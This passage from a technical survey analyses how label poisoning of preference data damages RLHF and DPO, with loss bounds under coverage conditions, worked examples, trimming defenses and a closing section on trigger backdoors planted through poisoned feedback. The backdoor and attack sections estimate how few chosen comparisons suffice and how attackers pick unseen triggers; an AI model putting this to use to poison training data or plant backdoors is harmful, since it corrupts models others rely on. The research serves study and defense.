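The table sets C_rel = 1 and ε = 0.01, and limits honest reward differences to 1.10.

| Share testing humor (p) | Target's humor score | ε√(C_rel/p) | Reward difference the attacker can hide | Loss no learner can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

The actual losses are about four times the formula in the first three rows, because near an even split the log-odds change four times as fast as the winning share. In the last row, the attacker can corrupt more labels than hiding the largest reward difference requires. At p = ε the formula becomes √(C_rel · ε), which is the rate in the upper bounds. If even fewer comparisons test humor, the loss falls again, because a fixed C_rel then keeps the target closer to plain.

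For any one dataset, the damage is still roughly linear in ε. If 4% of the comparisons test humor and ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the unavoidable loss falls from 0.22 to 0.02. The square root appears when the guarantee has to hold for every dataset with the same C_rel. In the worst such dataset at ε = 0.001, only 0.4% of the comparisons test humor, and the loss is 0.07. A developer who can see that 4% of the comparisons test humor can therefore guarantee a smaller loss than a bound based on C_rel alone can.

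### Checking the example against earlier results

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of data to prove that squared prediction errors of order εR² can be unavoidable, where R is the size of the true predictions. When a target policy has C_rel = 1, a typical prediction error of √ε · R can cause an equally large loss of reward, as it does here for the slightly humorous and slightly solemn policies.

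The humor example also goes further than the two-arm problem of Zhang and colleagues. In that problem, a learner that knows ε can ignore the doubtful arm and still satisfy its guarantee, because the data cover that arm poorly. The learner cannot do this in the humor example, because the target has C_rel = 1 in both worlds.

The argument also carries over to numerical rewards. Suppose a plain response earns 0.5 on average, and the very humorous response, which supplies 1% of the data, earns either 1 or 0. The slightly humorous response then earns 0.55 and the slightly solemn one 0.45, or the reverse. C_rel is at most 2.3 when measured on the features of the responses themselves, as Zhang and colleagues do. An attacker who replaces the very humorous response's rewards with coin tosses of 0 and 1 forces a loss of at least 0.05, or √ε/2. So no pessimism penalty can give a guarantee that is linear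 in ε and depends on the data only through C_rel. A better penalty could still help on particular datasets.

The coefficient from Ye and colleagues passes the same test. For this one-step problem with a large dataset, their definition gives CC ≈ √(C_rel/p) as long as p is well above ε. Their poisoning term is then ε√(C_rel/p), as before. At p = ε, the term is √(C_rel · ε) divided by about 1.6. Their bound is linear in the amount of corruption only while the coefficient stays fixed, and the coefficient grows as the evidence becomes thinner. Their simpler bound, based on the smallest eigenvalue, would give ε/p. At p = 0.04 that is 0.25, five times the 0.05 from the weighted coefficient.

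### How much a covered policy can depend on rare evidence

Each coverage condition limits the target differently. The table is for the case where a share ε of the comparisons test humor, so the attacker controls all the evidence about it. Each entry is the largest average humor score a target can have under that condition. The unavoidable loss is proportional to this score.

| Condition | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | Growth |
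|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio at most 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | ε |
| Average density ratio at most 2 | 0.11 | 0.01 | √ε |
| C_rel at most 1, with shared features | 0.1 | 0.01 | √ε |

For the density ratios, the target reaches its average score by sometimes giving the very humorous response. If that response makes up 0.01% of the data, the target can give it for at most 0.1% of prompts when the largest ratio is limited to 10, but for about 1% when the average ratio is limited to 2, because a high ratio on so few responses barely raises the average.

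The second row matters for SquareχPO because Weng and colleagues draw both responses in each pair from the reference policy. If that policy gives the humorous response 1% of the time, about 2% of the comparisons compare it with a plain one. An attacker who can choose labels can hide the preference by changing the labels on a quarter of these comparisons, or 0.5% of the dataset. Suppose the target gives the humorous response 11% of the time if people like it and never if they dislike it. No learner can then guarantee a loss below 0.06 relative to both targets, even though C_avg is only about 2. Repeating the calculation at smaller ε gives a loss of order √ε.

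Weng and colleagues leave stronger attackers as an open problem. This example shows that their linear rate cannot hold against an attacker who chooses the labels, at least when coverage is measured only by C_avg. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, uniform-rate corruption would affect about two of the 200 relevant ones. If randomly assigning pairs to annotators makes an attack resemble uniform-rate corruption, it can therefore improve the rate from √ε to ε.

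Under C_rel, the loss can follow a square root only because responses share features. With one feature per response, C_rel equals the largest density ratio and the loss is linear. The linear rate doesn't apply to the slightly humorous response because that response never appears in the data, and its estimated value comes entirely from the very humorous one. Language models routinely rely on this kind of inference, so the largest density ratio is usually infinite for them and can't guarantee the better, linear rate.

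### The modulus of continuity

To reason about two worlds that look alike, statisticians use the modulus of continuity, which is the largest difference in some quantity between two distributions within a given distance of each other. David Donoho and Richard Liu used it to find the best possible rates of estimation. Mengjie Chen, Chao Gao and Zhao Ren later applied it to Huber's contamination model, in which an attacker supplies a share ε of the data. They measured distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation distance between two honest distributions is at most ε/(1−ε), they can produce identical contaminated data, and no estimator can then tell which of the two the honest data came from.

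In preference learning, we want to know how much better the target is than a baseline. For each compared pair, let D be the absolute difference between two worlds in the first response's chance of winning. If the attacker changes only labels, the total variation distance between the worlds is the average of D over the compared pairs. An attacker who changes a share ε of the labels can make the two worlds look alike only if this average is at most 2ε.

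The average of D² depends on how the differences are distributed across pairs. If every pair has D = 0.02, the average of D² is 0.0004, and its square root is 0.02. If 4% of the pairs have D = 0.5 and the rest have D = 0, the average of D is still 0.02, but the average of D² is 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. An attacker who can choose labels can create this concentrated pattern. Uniform-rate corruption limits D to about 2ε in every pair, which is why the mean squared error in the analysis by Weng and colleagues is of order ε².

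Coverage conditions differ in which of these averages they carry over from the data to the target. If the target produces no pair more than C times as often as the data do, the average of D under the target is at most C times its average in the data, or 2Cε. C_rel and C_avg instead bound the target's error through an average of squares. That average can be of order ε, so the resulting bound is of order √ε. Chen and colleagues mention that an existing method could be adapted to give an optimal average absolute error, linear in ε, without any condition on how the features are spread. They consider this guarantee too weak for choosing actions. It would be strong enough if the largest density ratio were bounded.

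The same reasoning limits the damage in one-step problems. A learner with unlimited data and computing time could keep every reward function consistent with the observed data, allowing for tampering by an attacker with budget ε. It could then choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across those functions. If reward differences never exceed 1.10, this learner's loss at ε = 0.01 is at most 0.53 · √C_rel. The humor example shows that no learner can guarantee a loss below 0.22 when C_rel is 1. So for attacks on labels, the best possible rate under a bound on C_rel is √(C_rel · ε), up to a factor that depends on the range of rewards.

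### Data without rare, decisive comparisons

The example depends on a direction along which the two options do not differ in nearly all comparisons but differ greatly in a few. Conditions that rule out this pattern can restore a rate close to ε even when coverage is partial.

Bakshi and Prasad (2020) study one such condition, hypercontractivity, in *Robust Linear Regression*. It requires that, in every direction, each higher moment of the features up to order k be at most a constant times the corresponding power of the second moment. For k = 4, this limits the ratio of the average fourth power to the square of the average second power. For the humor scores, this ratio is 0.01/0.01², or 100, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and it grows without limit as the humor comparisons become rarer.

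Bakshi and Prasad find the best possible rates for linear regression when an attacker can change both features and responses. The errors below are typical prediction errors on honest data at ε = 0.01, with noise of size one and constants omitted.

| Highest moment controlled (k) | Noise independent of the features | Any noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ε^(3/4), or 0.032 | ε^(1/2), or 0.1 |
| 8 | ε^(7/8), or 0.018 | ε^(3/4), or 0.032 |

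They prove matching lower bounds by constructing pairs of distributions that an attacker can make look alike. Their algorithms reach these rates in polynomial time, although the number of examples needed grows roughly as d raised to a multiple of k. They also prove that if only the second moment is bounded, an attacker can cause an error that does not shrink as ε falls, even if the honest data lie exactly on a line. In the humor example, the loss does shrink, like √ε, because the features and rewards are bounded.

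These errors measure how well an estimator predicts on its training data, so they do not require uniform coverage. A target's error is at most √C_rel times the prediction error. For comparisons with sub-Gaussian features, trimmed maximum likelihood has a prediction error of about 0.046 at ε = 0.01. With C_rel = 4, the bound for a pessimistic learner is therefore about 0.09, before constants and the factor for the sigmoid's slope. A guarantee based only on C_rel would give √(4 × 0.01), or 0.2.

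So coverage can be partial without slowing the rate if the evidence in each direction the target uses is spread over many comparisons. A developer can check this before anyone labels a pair by computing the fourth-moment ratio in the directions where the policy is likely to move. If the ratio is high, 400 comparisons between a mildly humorous response and a plain one are safer than 100 between a very humorous response and a plain one. When the mild responses score 0.5, both sets contribute the same second moment, but an attacker would have to control four times as many labels to decide the whole mild set.

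### What one-step problems leave open

The floor of order √ε applies to tasks with many steps, since a one-step choice can be part of a longer task. It is unknown how the floor should grow with the horizon H. The upper bounds contain factors such as H² and H^(5/2), while the proof of the known linear lower bound yields only a factor of H. The argument about the largest density ratio does not carry over directly, because it assumes that the attacker changes only labels. In a long task the attacker may also falsify where actions lead, and those errors can build up from step to step.

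Ye and colleagues' method handles false transitions, but only for numerical rewards. They define corruption by how far it changes the expected reward plus the value of the next situation, and they assume it happens during data collection. Nika and colleagues point out that this definition has no clear meaning when the data contain preferences instead of rewards. To extend the method to preferences, someone would first have to find a measure of corruption that suits both the labels and the transitions.

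The generalized coverage ratio ν depends on the choice of covariance matrix. With the difference covariance, the humor example gives a loss of order ε√ν. More generally, in one-step problems with numerical rewards, changing a share ε of the rewards by at most 1 each moves a least-squares estimate of the target's value by at most ε√ν. This bound assumes that ν comes from the same data and that no feature vector is longer than 1.

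Mandal and colleagues, however, compute ν from the average covariance Σ_avg and assume only a finite C_rel for the differences. Under those conditions, the loss can still be of order √ε. Suppose one source always gives a very humorous response, and the other does so 99% of the time and otherwise gives a plain one. Σ_avg is then 3.97 for humor, because most pairs contain two humorous responses, but whether people like humor can be learned from only 1% of the comparisons. For targets with scores of 0.9 and 1.1, ν is below 0.1 and C_rel is still 1. An attacker can hide the sign of the preference as before, and the unavoidable loss is again 0.11. The √ε in their result for bounded ν is therefore the best possible rate under their assumptions. It is an open question whether an algorithm could reach a linear rate in long tasks if ν were also computed from the differences.

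Even in one-step problems, the coverage factors in the published bounds are larger than the argument from total variation requires. The reward term of Mandal and colleagues contains d^(1/4), while the upper limit above depends on the number of features only through C_rel and the range of rewards. That limit assumes honest features and unlimited data. If the attacker also rewrites responses, the learner no longer knows which pairs the honest data contained, and the right factor may be different. No single number in use seems to describe the danger fully. When C_rel is 1, the loss can be 0.04 if every comparison tests humor and 0.22 if 4% do. The weighted coefficient of Ye and colleagues differs between these cases, but it depends on the corruption level as well as on the data.

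The learner in the total-variation argument must consider every possible reward function and policy, which is impractical with many features. A faster algorithm may have a larger error, and a square root of ε can appear for that reason alone. For example, the sparse method of Tran and colleagues has a poisoning term proportional to s√ε even under uniform coverage, where s is the number of relevant features. Zhang and colleagues' method, which ignores sparsity, has a term proportional to √d · ε when adjusted to the same scaling. With s = 10 and d = 10,000, the two are equal at ε = 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues' term is smaller below that. Tran and colleagues hope to improve s√ε to √(sε), which would still contain the square root of ε.

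Weng and colleagues proved their linear rate for the squared loss, but DPO, which developers use to train language models, uses the log loss. They could not extend the proof to the log loss because one false label can change it by an unlimited amount. They list the extension as an open problem, even for attackers who corrupt labels at a uniform rate. Limiting the range of the fitted rewards would limit how much one label can change the log loss, so the obstacle may lie partly in the method of proof.

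## What experiments on trained models show

A direct test of diversity as a defense would compare models trained on two datasets of the same size, with the same share of poisoned labels, that differ only in how well the comparisons cover the feature space. The attacker would choose the most damaging labels separately for each dataset. Because better coverage also improves a model trained on honest labels, the experimenter would also train a model on a clean version of each dataset, then compare how much poisoning reduces performance in each case.

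Experiments on language models usually vary the share of poisoned data or the method of attack, not the coverage of the comparison data. The penalty simulation by Zhang and colleagues varied coverage while holding the poisoned share, ε, fixed, but it used numerical rewards and only three features. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world, a toy task in which an agent moves between squares, and leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work. Han and colleagues trained a language model on well-chosen pairs and on arbitrary ones, both with honest labels. Repeating their experiment with the same share of labels flipped in both datasets would test the question directly.

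### Random flips in a small model

Weng and colleagues trained GPT2-large on labels after a privacy mechanism had flipped each label with a probability of 38%. They compared three loss functions that all account for the flipping. Their first dataset was the 1,697 synthetic financial preferences that Zhou and colleagues had used. The second came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety judgments. They drew 1,697 pairs from the 10,813 in which exactly one response was safe, and used 1,442 for preference training, 85 for validation and 170 for testing.

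Another language model, Llama 3 70B, then chose between each trained model's answers and those of the supervised model it started from. On the safety data, the models trained with the three losses won 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.6% of comparisons, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 2.8 points over five runs. On the financial data, all three won about 65%. The choice of loss made no visible difference, and training still helped even though more than a third of the labels were wrong.

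A model can withstand so many false labels because random flips weaken every preference without reversing any. If 75% of honest labels favor a response, 56% still do after random flipping at this rate. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could produce a tie by flipping 25% of them. Random flips mainly increase the number of labels needed, to about 17 times as many for the same precision on an evenly matched pair. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about poisoning, and they do not vary coverage.

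### Flips that an attacker chooses

Much smaller shares are enough when an attacker picks the labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Junlin Wu and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who flip labels to promote or demote a chosen kind of output. In the most extreme case, the attack succeeded every time with 0.3% of the data poisoned. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original dataset, which made language models mention a chosen entity in a positive or negative light.

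A linear reward model suggests how 0.3% could be enough. To reverse a preference that 75% of honest labels support, an attacker has to flip more than a quarter of the comparisons that test it. Flipping 0.3% of the dataset can therefore reverse the preference only if fewer than 1.2% of the comparisons test it. Both results are compatible with thin coverage being the cause, but neither shows that it was.

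In their 2026 study of attacks on log-linear DPO, Yang and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of flips needed to reach a given target policy. At the target's weights, the honest labels produce a gradient that pulls training back toward the honest solution. The flips have to cancel this gradient. No difference feature in their setting is longer than 2, so each flip can cancel at most 2β of it, and the attacker needs at least

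(length of the gradient at the target) / (2β)

flips. This limit rises with coverage. Suppose 400 of 10,000 comparisons differ by one unit of courtesy, the more courteous response wins 75% of them, and the attacker wants the policy to ignore courtesy. Leaving regularization aside, the honest gradient has length 400 × 0.25 × β, or 100β. The limit is then 50 flips, and the attack actually takes 100 because each pair differs by only one unit. If 4,000 comparisons tested courtesy, it would take 1,000.

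However, another experiment in the same study seems to suggest that diversity helps the attacker. On Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes, one of the two attack methods worked substantially better when the difference features overlapped less. Yang and colleagues measure this overlap by coherence, which is high if even one pair of comparisons has difference features pointing in nearly the same or opposite directions.

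However, coherence and coverage are different properties. A dataset that spreads 1,000 comparisons evenly over ten perpendicular directions has the best possible coverage but also the highest possible coherence, because many of its comparisons are identical. The experiment also measures how well one search method finds a suitable set of flips. Less overlap makes that search easier because the effects of individual flips are easier to separate, but it does not lower the number of flips that the best possible attack would need. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that varied comparisons make an attack harder to find.

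### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also uses the fixed effect of each flip to build a defense, Trim-K Robust-DPO. The method scores each pair as β times the length of its difference feature, which is the size of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. It then removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips, and runs DPO on the rest. The scores do not depend on the labels, so the attacker cannot change them by flipping. A second version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives less weight to those with high scores.

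Trim-K removes the same pairs whether or not anyone has attacked them. It is not designed to identify false labels, unlike trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards the labels that fit worst.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have difference features of length 2 and the others have length 0.2. An attacker with 100 flips can shift the average gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.02β. After the defender removes the 100 long pairs, the same attacker can shift it by only 0.002β. The price is whatever the long pairs would have taught the model. Yang and colleagues bound this cost as well, and the total error in the gradient is at most

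(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N−K),

where N is the number of pairs, S is the sum of the K highest scores, and δ is the next highest score.

This formula alone gives no reason to trim, because K flips shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is never more than the bound for Trim-K. Trimming can still be better in practice if the long pairs would have little effect on training when honestly labeled, because the first term then greatly overstates the effect of removing them. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods.

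As in the earlier proofs, the error in the weights is at most the gradient error divided by the curvature. The curvature depends on how well the remaining pairs cover the feature space, and trimming can reduce that coverage. Suppose 400 equally long pairs test humor, all other pairs are shorter, and the humorous response wins 300 to 100. An attacker with 100 flips can only force a tie. But if the defender first removes 100 of these pairs and the honest result among the rest is 225 to 75, the same number of flips reverses the preference, changing the result to 125 to 175.

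In a dataset with only 100 humor pairs, the defender would remove all of them. This would discard every honest label about humor, but an attacker able to flip 100 labels could have falsified them all.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data), and UltraFeedback-Binarized (pairs of rated model responses). Trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Soft-Trim-K gave a smoother trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping useful data. A quadratic penalty on the weights could limit the change an attack caused, but it also moved the result away from what ordinary DPO produces on clean data.

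A short calculation illustrates this last trade-off for the developer with 960 accuracy pairs and 40 courtesy pairs. Without a penalty, honest labels give courtesy a weight of 1.10, and flipping ten labels reduces it to zero. With a penalty of 0.005w² on a weight of w, subtracted from the average log-likelihood, honest labels give a weight of only 0.51, and the same ten flips again reduce it to zero. The penalty cuts the damage by about half because it has already removed about half of the weight, even with honest labels. A penalty of this size shrinks the weights of well-tested features less, so more even coverage would let the developer use it while weakening the courtesy preference less.

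### What the features are when the network learns them

All these calculations assume fixed features. This assumption holds exactly for a reward model if the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer. Developers usually train more of the network, so the features change during training, partly because of the poisoned comparisons.

In their attack study, Yang and colleagues show what replaces the difference feature for a general policy. Flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by β times

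∇ ln π(a₁|s) − ∇ ln π(a₀|s),

apart from its sign, where ∇ means the gradient with respect to all trainable parameters. For a log-linear policy this is just the difference feature. For a neural network it depends on the current parameters and has one entry for each of them, which is about 774 million for GPT2-large. A developer could estimate coverage from these vectors at the start of training, but the estimate would become less reliable as the parameters moved.

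Learned features could make an attack weaker or stronger. If a network represents courtesy and patience with a single feature, honest comparisons about patience also protect the preference for courtesy, but false labels about patience affect it too. The defense study by Yang and colleagues includes only preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies, so it gives limited evidence about which effect is larger.

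Human preferences may also fail to be linear in any features the network has. The proof by Weng and colleagues lets us compare this problem with poisoning. They code a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and treat corruption at a uniform rate ε as if the best available model misstated the average label by up to 2ε. A model that is wrong about winning chances by up to five percentage points misstates the average by up to 0.1, which contributes as much to their bound as poisoning 5% of the labels. If the reward model fits preferences this badly, better features would improve the guarantee more than reducing ε from 1% to 0.5%, which would hardly change it.

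### Effective dimension

Final-layer features often have thousands of entries, which would make the limit of order dε useless if every direction mattered equally. Effective dimension is a way to count only the directions in which the data vary appreciably. If the difference covariance has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, a common definition is

d_eff(t) = λ₁/(λ₁ + t) + … + λ_d/(λ_d + t).

A direction counts as almost 1 if its second moment is far above the threshold t, and as almost 0 if the second moment is far below t.

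Suppose a network has 4,096 features. Ten directions have eigenvalues of 0.095, and the other 4,086 share a total of 0.05.

| Threshold t | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 59 |
| 0.0001 | 455 |

A network therefore has no single effective dimension, but ε is a natural threshold for poisoning. If comparisons differ by about one unit, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data can supply as much evidence as all the honest labels do in a direction with second moment ε. At ε = 0.01, the honest labels supply far more evidence than the attacker can in the ten main directions, and far less in the other 4,086.

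This is encouraging if only the ten main directions affect people's preferences, because the number of directions times ε is then 0.1, compared with 41 for all 4,096. But the learner benefits only if it keeps its weights in the other directions small. If training instead fits every consistent pattern in the labels, an attacker can use any of the 4,086 weak directions. A low effective dimension may reduce the data needed to learn ordinary preferences, but it does not show that the model will ignore an unusual feature.

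### The number or the share of poisoned examples

The theory expresses an attacker's power as a share of the dataset, which is the right measure when honest comparisons test the preference under attack. In the courtesy example, collecting ten times as much data with the same mix raises the required number of flips from 100 to 1,000, but the share stays at 1%. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Nika and colleagues likewise found that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the original dataset.

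*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found a different result in pretraining. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The poisoned samples were text documents, not preference comparisons, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to RLHF, but the result raises the question of when a fixed number of poisoned comparisons might be enough.

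*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing well under 0.1% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, could change which language model ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, were less sensitive to removing votes.

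An attack that exploits this sensitivity may do little harm. Suppose the two leading models have been compared 1,000 times and one has won 505 to 495. Flipping six votes, about 0.01% of a dataset of 57,000, reverses their order. But the estimated difference in reward was only 0.02, so choosing the second model instead of the first sacrifices almost no reward. A company that wants to top a leaderboard may care about those six votes, but a developer training a policy has little reason to. Coverage matters more when a few votes decide between options that differ greatly, as in the example with two groups of responses.

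### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a secret word. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied attackers who use false preferences to make a model give harmful answers to any request that contains the trigger. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the harmful response fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The final policy was harder to corrupt, and the backdoor seldom survived reinforcement learning when the attacker poisoned less than 5% of the data.

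Training directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, removes some of that protection. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO when the attacker selected influential examples. It compares this with the 4% or more needed for methods based on PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. One plausible reason is that DPO fits the policy to the poisoned responses themselves, whereas an attacker targeting PPO can corrupt the reward but does not control which responses the policy tries during training.

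In a linear reward model, the trigger's presence alone cannot affect which response is preferred. Both responses answer the same prompt, so a feature that records only whether the prompt contains the trigger cancels when their rewards are subtracted. The attacker needs a feature that equals 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and the response is harmful, and 0 otherwise. If clean data never include the trigger, this feature is always 0 before the attack, so its second moment is zero and the attacker supplies all the evidence about it.

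This could explain why a fixed number of examples is sometimes enough. Suppose honest labels give harmful responses a reward of −3 relative to safe ones. The attacker adds m comparisons with the trigger, all labeled in favor of the harmful response. Training maximizes the total log-likelihood minus w²/2, where w is the weight of the combined feature. The best w satisfies

m · σ(3 − w) = w.

Six poisoned comparisons give w = 3, which makes the harmful response score the same as the safe one when the trigger is present. About 127 give w = 6, which gives the harmful response a predicted 95% chance of winning. The equation doesn't include the size of the clean dataset, so the same 127 comparisons would be enough in a dataset of 10,000, where they are about 1.3% of the data, or in a dataset of a million, where they are about 0.013%. If the developer increased the penalty in proportion to the size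 of the dataset, the number of poisoned comparisons required would grow in proportion too.

When honest comparisons also contain the trigger, the attacker needs more false comparisons as the dataset grows. If 0.1% of honest comparisons contain it and the safe response wins 95% of these, a dataset of a million has 950 that favor the safe response and 50 that don't, so the attacker has to add 900 false comparisons to produce a tie. In a dataset of 10,000, about nine are enough. The attacker's share of the data therefore determines the outcome, as it does for ordinary preferences. Diversity protects against a backdoor in this way only if the dataset happens to include the trigger. An attacker who knows the dataset can choose a trigger that isn't in it, since there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters alone.

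A developer could try to teach the model to ignore strange strings in general by adding honest comparisons that contain many of them. Suppose the network has a single feature for all strange strings and another for the attacker's string. Without the extra data, the false comparisons raise both weights equally, and about 63 of them are enough to bring the sum of the weights to 6. The honest comparisons hold the general weight near zero, so the attack is still possible but needs 127 false comparisons, about twice as many.

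They also make the backdoor harder to find. Without them, the general weight is 3, so any strange string makes the harmful response as attractive as the safe one, and testers might notice. The model behaves normally with them until someone enters the exact trigger. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu and colleagues found that the effects of poisoning can spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so this kind of leakage occurs in language models. That finding does not show whether more varied clean data would reduce the leakage in practice.

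A backdoor can barely affect the usual measure of damage, the suboptimality gap, because the gap averages over prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and each failure lowers the reward by 3, the average loss is 0.00003. A policy can therefore satisfy any of the theoretical guarantees and still fail every time someone uses the trigger. To measure the danger, the developer would have to evaluate the policy on prompts with the trigger, and clean data may contain no comparisons that cover them.

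Pessimism offers some protection when the developer has a trusted reference policy that refuses harmful requests even when they contain the trigger. The learner keeps the reference policy's answer because the few comparisons containing the trigger are too little evidence for changing it, and this works even if the trigger is unknown. For the same reason, equally rare honest evidence has no effect, such as a specialist's corrections to answers about an uncommon disease.
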